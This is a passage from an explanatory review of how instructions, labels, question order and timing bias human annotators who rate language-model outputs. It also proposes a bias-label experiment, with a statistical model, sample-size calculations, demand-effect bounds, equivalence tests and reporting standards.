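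The paper's summary also wrongly attributes a 13.2-point change in mean ratings to removing inconsistent annotators. In the detailed analysis, that figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

A careful annotator can also have a high ratio. It is sensible to rate a request for ways to gain a child's trust online at 100 and a parent's question about online safety at 10, but an annotator who did so would look inconsistent if both requests belonged to the same theme. The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings on average, so excluding the others may remove a more permissive view along with some noise. The analysis shows that the choice of annotators can change a verdict, but it cannot show what changing the instructions would do.

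Ghafouri and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of wording, using three pairs of PluriHarms requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. But people also rate an identical item differently when they see it again, so these gaps combine the effect of wording with ordinary inconsistency.

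The average ratings separate the two better because random changes tend to cancel out. The average differed by 14.9 points between two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, by 1.1 points between two about security research, and not at all between two about executives at Goldman Sachs. Almost all of the effect comes from the reactor pair. The higher-rated reactor request mentioned "ignoring alarms", which annotators might reasonably have considered more reckless than the wording of the other.

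The researchers also ran a small survey in which fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = .025) but not the other.

The survey's published results are inconsistent. The average and standard deviation of the two shifts imply that the larger shift was at least about 26 points. Yet only about 13% of participants, or two people, reportedly changed any rating by 15 points or more. Even if both had changed their ratings by the full range of the scale, an average shift of 26 points would be practically impossible.

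The researchers mainly changed the wording of the requests that people judged, not the instructions for judging them. They also wrote two versions of a question about a chatbot's answer, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?", but reported shifts only for the reworded requests. The results suggest that surface wording can matter, but the survey is far too small to show how much.

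### When a change in scores is an error

Differences between layouts are noise if every tweet has a correct label, but if the labels from different layouts are equally valid, as Kern and colleagues point out, the researchers have unintentionally changed what their models are learning to detect. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that annotators can have three roles, which lead to different conclusions about when an instruction distorts a rating. The argument is philosophical, and Coyne notes that researchers still need to test how much instructions affect annotators.

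| Annotators' role | Question that suits the role | When an instruction causes an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | "Which best fits company policy?" | It moves answers away from what the developer would say |
| Provide evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | It moves answers away from the truth |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | It moves answers away from what the community thinks |
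| Decide with authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | It steers annotators towards someone else's decision |

In the extension model, annotators stand in for developers who cannot judge every response themselves. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT in 2022. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product responds to customers, and if it sets the standard, it remains clearly responsible for the results. Under this approach, instructions that do not change scores have failed. An error checklist is an improvement if it leads annotators to weigh mistakes as the developer would, even if ordinary users would weigh them differently. The main objection is that a small,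 unrepresentative group makes decisions that affect everyone who uses the system.

The evidence model is more convincing when annotators know something that developers don't, such as the right dose of a medicine or whether a phrase offends people in a particular community. Asking several people helps because their mistakes partly cancel out. If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If a note reading "This text is biased" leads all five to agree with it, the majority is right only as often as the note is. Instructions can provide useful background, but telling annotators the answer removes the benefit of asking several people.

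The dialect experiment shows how hard this test can be to apply. Learning how African American English uses certain words could help annotators better judge whether its speakers would take offence. The new ratings plausibly became more accurate, but Sap and colleagues did not check this by comparing them with ratings from a separate group of speakers.

In the authority model, annotators make a decision instead of reporting a fact. Coyne recommends this model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Reasonable people may disagree about what the chatbot should do even when the fact is clear. A representative group could settle the matter legitimately, much as a jury does, if the developer agrees to accept the result. Being hired does not give crowdworkers this authority, and few groups of annotators are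 representative enough to claim it.

If annotators do have this authority, a developer who trains them on worked examples or removes those who disagree is overruling the people it asked to decide. Telling annotators how their answers will be used would still be appropriate, but it could change those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow.

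Annotators often have to guess whose standards to apply. Coyne points out that OpenAI's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but were not clearly told whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own views. When instructions leave this unclear, a small change in wording could alter scores by changing whose standards annotators think they should use. Annotators may also disagree partly because they chose different standards.

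Layout effects are difficult to defend under any of these models, because whether a tweet is hateful under a developer's policy or a community's standard doesn't depend on whether the question about hate speech has its own screen. Differences in labels between layouts therefore don't reflect differences in values, though one layout may still produce better labels than another, for example by making people consider each question properly.

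Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, whereas calling an instruction effect "contamination" assumes that annotators already had one. If they are right, no wording can recover a preference that existed before the question, and evaluators can only choose which influences to allow. Evaluators can still tell annotators what to consider ("Check whether the summary leaves out one side's arguments") without telling them what to conclude ("This summary is biased").

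An overall quality score makes the dispute harder to settle because it combines several kinds of judgement. Coyne would collect these separately, using the developer's standard for style, expert evidence for factual accuracy, community views for offensiveness and a representative group for political controversies. On this view, the same instruction could properly guide raters on one part of the score but interfere with their judgement on another. Separate ratings would not settle how much each part should count.

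## How to design an evaluation that prevents or measures these effects

Once evaluators have decided which influences they want on a rating, they can keep out many of the others by controlling what annotators know and the order in which they work. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), an economics paper, concludes that good design normally deals with demand effects and that researchers can bound the effects where doubts remain.

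### Hiding the source and the condition

Annotators who don't know which model wrote a response cannot reward or punish it for the model's name. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on risky decisions and described the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure. Three annotators then rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, which description it had received, or how the model had scored its own advice. The answer to the failure version came first in exactly half of the pairs. The annotators still rated the answers to the failure version as presenting more risk (3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.24), and labels could not have caused this difference.

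Blinding fails when annotators can tell the source of an answer from its text. An answer that repeated "a 40% chance that it will not work" would show which description the model had received. The three annotators were also familiar with text from language models and might have recognised a model's style. Zhang and colleagues do not report asking them to guess the source of each answer.

After the last rating, evaluators can easily add a test that asks annotators to guess the source of each response. If two sources are equally common, annotators who guess at random should get between 43% and 57% of 200 guesses right. A higher rate suggests that they could identify the source from the text. Evaluators can delete a model's references to its own name, but removing its headings, lists or typical tone would change the response that annotators are judging.

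Blinding removes useful information when the hidden fact matters to the judgement, as the dialect of a tweet may. It also prevents bias only from information the evaluator thinks to hide. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), reviewers compared 30 pairs of texts in random order without model names, but they saw a checklist of requirements before judging overall quality, so criteria priming could still have affected their judgements.

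The people who run the evaluation can give hints too. In *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, Schoch, Yang and Ji describe a 2012 experiment in which participants tended to prefer whichever system they thought the interviewer had built, even when it was worse. Online annotators rarely meet a researcher, but a project manager who answers their questions could have a similar influence. It is safer if the manager doesn't know which system is new.

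### Neutral wording

The question "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" implies that A is more fluent. Schoch and colleagues suggest asking how the two sentences compare in fluency, which removes the hint with no drawback.

Hints in the instructions' examples are harder to notice. Researchers who have spent months reading one system's outputs may choose examples that resemble them, and annotators may then use those examples as an anchor. An evaluator could avoid this by taking examples from a system outside the comparison. Schoch and colleagues support their advice with invented examples and research from other fields, so they do not show how large these effects are in annotation.

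Even a neutral question can leave annotators to decide whose standards to apply. An evaluator can test how much this matters by giving a random half of the annotators a different neutral question. If the two halves rank the systems differently, the ranking depends on the wording.

### Keeping overall scores and criterion ratings apart

Asking for the overall score before the criteria keeps the checklist from influencing that score, but only for the first text. By the second text, the annotator has already used the checklist and expects to use it again. To get unprimed scores for ten texts, an evaluator has to collect all ten overall scores before showing annotators the checklist, then ask them to go through the texts again. The second reading costs money, and tired annotators may mark fewer faults. The overall scores may also influence the criterion ratings that follow, as judging a whole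 news article seems to have influenced ratings of its parts.

Collecting accuracy ratings and overall scores from different people prevents either from influencing the other. It also removes the correlation that arises when the same person gives both ratings, which complicates Hosking and colleagues' result. However, the evaluator has to pay more people to read the same texts, and can no longer see how a person's accuracy rating relates to their overall score. The method fails if the groups differ in other ways, so the evaluator should assign people to the tasks at random, offer the same hourly pay, and give both groups the same advice about looking up facts.

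Ratings on one criterion can also influence ratings on another. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had 208 people each write captions for 20 images, and graders judged whether the captions were interesting, effortful and accurate. When they asked ChatGPT for all three grades at once, it sometimes gave identical grades with the same justification, so they used a separate prompt for each criterion. They also had three graduate students rate the criteria separately.

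Human grading took an average of 54 hours per student and cost $6,480 in total, compared with $11.67 for ChatGPT. Separate ratings probably protect less against spillover in people than in models. ChatGPT started fresh with each prompt, but a student who has just found a caption dull will remember that when rating its accuracy. Almog and colleagues got the same main finding from ChatGPT's grades when it graded all three criteria together.

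The order of the criteria can also affect ratings, at least those from AI judges. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), reordering nine criteria for judging business ventures shifted GPT-4o's ratings on all nine and GPT-5's on five. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) warns that correcting an AI judge for the order of the score options does not correct it for the order of the criteria.

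There is less evidence about how question order affects people. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked every participant two questions in the same order and tried the reverse order only on o3, an OpenAI model. The model's answers barely changed, but the paper acknowledges that this is weak evidence about human participants. Giving each annotator the criteria in a different random order is an easy precaution, although a form that keeps changing would be slower to fill in.

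### Random order and timing

The text an annotator has just read can affect the next score. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) analysed scores for machine translations that groups of crowdworkers had read in the same order. A single worker's scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging over 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12, because the same good translation had raised everyone's next score.

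Mathur and colleagues recommend showing the texts to each worker in a separate random order. The text that comes before a given one then differs from worker to worker, so its influence largely averages out. Randomising doesn't remove that influence from any single rating, so it helps less when only one or two people judge each text. In pairwise comparisons, researchers can show each response first in half of the cases, as Zhang and colleagues did.

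Timing can cause larger errors. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) studied several hundred thousand quality ratings of web pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings at 2 p.m. were almost 2 points above average, and ratings between 2 and 6 a.m. were far below it. Ratings also rose by about a point for each hour a judge kept working. These shifts matter because two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most.

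Assigning each annotator to a condition at random on arrival keeps all the conditions running at the same time. An evaluator who instead gathers unlabelled ratings one week and labelled ratings the next could mistake an unrelated change in ratings for a label effect. In April 2021, for example, a Bing score that normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day fell by nearly 1.5 points. The drop may have been due to a religious festival that changed some judges' routines, and it disappeared when Thomas and colleagues collected new ratings.

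### An experiment on bias labels

The missing experiment on bias labels could start with 25 political questions, such as whether rent control works. A researcher would write 50 texts, a balanced answer and a slanted one for each question, with each pair similar in length and style. People with a range of political views would first read the texts without labels, to confirm that only the slanted answers seem slanted.

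The researcher would then randomly assign annotators to four groups. Above every text, one group would see "This text is biased", another would see "This text is unbiased", a third would see a neutral note such as "This is text 4 of 10", and the fourth would see no note. Each annotator would read five balanced and five slanted texts, in a different random order for each person, and rate the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5. No annotator would see a checklist or both answers to the same question.

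Comparing the "biased" label with the neutral note isolates the effect of the label's content. Comparing the neutral note with no note shows whether merely adding a line above the text changes scores. It may well do so, since conservatives in one of the news experiments saw more bias in articles with any label, even "centre".

Including both slanted and balanced texts helps separate better detection of bias from general suspicion or a demand effect, either of which would lower all the scores.

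Annotators who see the label "This text is biased" above ten texts, half of them balanced, may stop believing it. The researcher could check for this by analysing only each annotator's first rating. Because the label is false for the balanced texts, the researcher should also explain the experiment to annotators afterwards.

### The model to fit

For the score *S* that annotator *i* gives text *j*, the researcher could fit

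S_ij = μ + β_B B_i + β_U U_i + β_O O_i + T_j (γ + γ_B B_i + γ_U U_i + γ_O O_i) + a_i + t_j + e_ij.

B_i is 1 if the annotator saw the "biased" label and 0 otherwise. U_i and O_i are defined the same way for the "unbiased" label and for no note, so μ is the average score with the neutral note. T_j is ½ for a slanted text and −½ for a balanced one. The term a_i is the annotator's general leniency, t_j is how good or bad the text is compared with others of its kind, and e_ij is noise. This is called a mixed-effects model. Thomas and colleagues used one to check that the effect of time of day did not simply come from different judges working at different hours.

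β_B is the mean change in score from the "biased" label, and γ_B is the label's effect on slanted texts minus its effect on balanced ones. If the label lowered scores by 0.40 points for slanted texts and 0.10 for balanced ones, β_B would be −0.25 and γ_B would be −0.30.

Reweighting requires criterion ratings from people who give no overall scores and see no labels. The researcher averages their ratings of each text on each aspect *k*, such as accuracy or fluency, and subtracts the average over all texts to get x_jk. A second model replaces the terms in T_j with

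Σ_k x_jk (w_k + r_k B_i),

plus similar terms for the other two groups. Here w_k is the weight of the aspect with the neutral note, and r_k is the change in that weight with the "biased" label. If r_k for accuracy were 0.2, an extra point of accuracy would add 0.2 points more to the overall score under the label than under the note.

β_B and r_k do not identify a cause without further evidence. β_B includes any drop in the average caused by reweighting, and r_k may reflect a change in what annotators notice. To separate a change in weights from a change in perception, the researcher needs another group of people to rate the outputs on each criterion while seeing the labels.

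### How many annotators

A reasonable planning figure for the effect of a bias label is 0.26 standard deviations, the effect of the authorship label in the second advice experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

independent ratings. With *d* = 0.26, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0676 ≈ 232.

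Ten ratings from one person are not independent, because a lenient annotator gives high scores throughout. If each person gives *m* ratings, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the researcher has to multiply *n* by the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each annotator gives ten ratings and the correlation is 0.2, *D* is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each group then needs 232 × 2.8 ≈ 650 ratings, from 65 annotators.

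| Ratings per annotator | Design effect | Ratings per group | Annotators per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 232 | 232 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 418 | 84 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 650 | 65 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 1,115 | 56 |

Going from ten ratings per person to twenty reduces the number of annotators by only nine per group and requires 465 more ratings. The correlation may also be higher than 0.2, because stable differences between raters explained about a quarter of the remaining variation in the advice study. With a correlation of 0.25, each group would need 76 annotators.

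The four groups need 260 annotators and 2,600 ratings in total. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 per pair of responses for overall scores. At that rate, the ratings would cost £390, not counting the criterion ratings or the recruitment website's fees. The researcher should name the main comparison in advance, for example "biased" against the neutral note, because testing every pair of groups makes a false positive more likely.

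The same sample could detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations between the label's effects on slanted and balanced texts. It could detect reweighting if the label changed the score by about 0.14 standard deviations for a text one standard deviation above average on some aspect. The 0.14 figure is optimistic because it assumes that all annotators in a group use the same weights and that the averaged criterion ratings contain no noise. The analysis of first ratings would have only 65 scores per group, so it could detect only large effects, of about 0.49 standard deviations or more.

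The number of texts also affects the precision of the estimate. If the label's true effect varied between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2, this would almost double the variance of the estimated average effect with five texts, but add about 9% with 50. The statistical model should therefore allow the label effect to differ between texts.

A researcher could save money by showing every annotator both kinds of note, on different texts. Each annotator's leniency would then cancel out, so about 38 annotators could replace the 130 in two separate groups. But seeing both notes would make it easier for annotators to guess the hypothesis. An influential survey study recommended such designs whenever possible, but *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that this recommendation rests on six experiments with relatively professional participants. Separate groups are safer for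 a first test.

### Checking what annotators noticed

A manipulation check tests whether annotators took in what the researcher told them. After the last rating, the researcher could ask them what they think the study is about, what the note above the texts said, and whether they believed it. Asking earlier would draw attention to the note. The main analysis should include all annotators, whatever their answers, to avoid the uneven exclusions that complicate the advice study.

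Participants may take in little of what they are told about a study. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand. Of those who were not told, 33% picked the right hypothesis from a list. In the first survey, explicitly stating the hypothesis raised the share of correct answers by only 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another.

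To measure demand effects, they compared two treatment effects:

(treated − control, told the hypothesis) − (treated − control, not told).

Suppose the "biased" label lowers the average score from 3.9 to 3.4 among annotators who don't know the hypothesis, and from 3.9 to 3.3 among those who do. The difference between the two label effects is −0.6 − (−0.5) = −0.1, so knowing the hypothesis made the label effect 0.1 points larger.

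Mummolo and Peterson found no reliable increase of this kind from the information alone. When they also offered workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $0.25 to confirm the hypothesis, one treatment effect grew by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. The bonus had no detectable effect in samples from a survey company, whose participants seemed less attentive. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) suggests that demand effects may be absent only because participants don't read carefully. If so, the result is less reassuring for annotation, where people are paid to read closely and may depend on the evaluator's approval for more work.

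Under cautious assumptions, Mummolo and Peterson estimate that participants who guess the hypothesis could inflate an effect by two or three percentage points, which they consider unimportant unless the effect is very small. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is 0.08 to 0.12 points. The authorship label in the second advice experiment changed quality ratings by 0.31 points, so a demand effect of 0.12 points could account for more than a third of a similar result.

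### Putting bounds on demand effects

Researchers can create demand effects on purpose instead of trying to remove them. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told some participants they expected people to do more of something than usual, and told others they expected less. If these hints are stronger than any hint already in the experiment, participants' behaviour without any hints should lie between the two groups' results.

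An annotation study could tell some annotators to expect unusually high scores and others to expect unusually low ones, both with and without the label.

| Hint | No label | "Biased" label |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers expect higher scores | 3.95 | 3.47 |
| None | 3.90 | 3.40 |
| Researchers expect lower scores | 3.85 | 3.33 |

The smallest drop consistent with these results is 3.85 − 3.47 = 0.38 points, and the largest is 3.95 − 3.33 = 0.62. A demand effect could therefore have changed the size of the 0.5-point drop but not produced all of it. The researcher would still have to add sampling uncertainty to this range.

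Across 11 tasks and about 19,000 participants, de Quidt and colleagues found that the gap between the two hints averaged 0.13 standard deviations. When they strengthened the hints by telling participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less than usual, the average gap grew to 0.6. Performance pay still increased effort under the strong hints, so the effect of pay did not depend on participants' wish to please.

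The strength of the hints could determine whether the bounds show the direction of a bias label's effect. With weak hints of average strength, the bounds around a label effect of 0.26 would run from about 0.13 to 0.39. With strong hints, they would run from −0.34 to 0.86, so the effect could be in either direction. De Quidt and colleagues think weak hints are enough for most experiments, because most contain only indirect hints. But a bias label is a direct hint, so the weak bounds might be too narrow.

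The method also assumes participants go along with the researcher's wishes instead of defying them. De Quidt and colleagues found strong support for this in their tasks, but an annotator who resents being told what to think could behave differently. The four extra groups in the table would need another 260 annotators, so it makes sense to run them only if the main experiment finds an effect.

### Showing that an effect is small

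To show that a label has little or no effect, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which is a test of whether the effect is smaller than a stated margin. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, which is to run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the effect is below the margin, and the other whether it is above the negative of the margin. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between those two limits.

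Suppose an evaluator is comparing systems whose average scores differ by 0.15 standard deviations, and therefore wants to rule out label effects of that size. If the experiment with 65 annotators per group found a label effect of −0.04, the 90% interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.11, which is inconclusive because it extends past −0.15. With 214 annotators per group, the same estimate would have an interval from −0.12 to 0.04, and the evaluator could conclude that the effect was too small to matter.

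The sample size comes from a formula like the earlier one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, provides tools for this calculation, and *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience study, gives the approximation. For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within a margin Δ when the true effect is zero, each group needs

n = 2 (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

independent ratings. A margin of 0.15 requires about 761, or roughly 2,130 after multiplying by the design effect of 2.8. The experiment with 65 annotators per group would have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence only within about 0.27.

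The researcher has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the data, since almost any result is "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough. Tomek and colleagues recommend stating the margin prominently and justifying it. They also note that an effect can be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin. With a large enough sample, a label might reliably lower scores by an amount too small to change a ranking.

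### What to report

Readers need to know what annotators saw to judge whether a label, a checklist or a leading question affected the scores. Schoch and colleagues examined a sample of papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that included a human evaluation, only 8 reported the wording of the questions.

Standard forms now exist for these details. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a template for recording a single human evaluation. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of how well models know Quebec French, includes a completed datasheet that covers the name and definition of each quality criterion, the size of the scale and how evaluators see it. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that researchers can answer most of the datasheet's questions before a study starts, including what evaluators will see and how much statistical power the sample provides. Answering them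 early makes it harder to change the main comparison after seeing the results.

For the proposed label experiment, the most important entries would look like this.

| Detail | What the researcher would disclose |
|---|---|
| Exact instructions | The full text and screenshots for all four groups, including every note and example |
| Question order | One overall score per text, texts in an individual random order, questions about the note after the tenth text |
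| What annotators knew | That a language model wrote the texts, but not which model, the hypothesis, or that the researcher had assigned the notes at random |
| Who gave which rating | 65 annotators per group for the overall scores, and different people for the criterion ratings |

The report should also state how many people dropped out of each group and how many failed the manipulation check. Publishing the individual ratings, with an anonymous code for each annotator, lets other researchers test for problems that don't show up in averages. The codes are needed to check whether an error mark and an overall score came from the same person.
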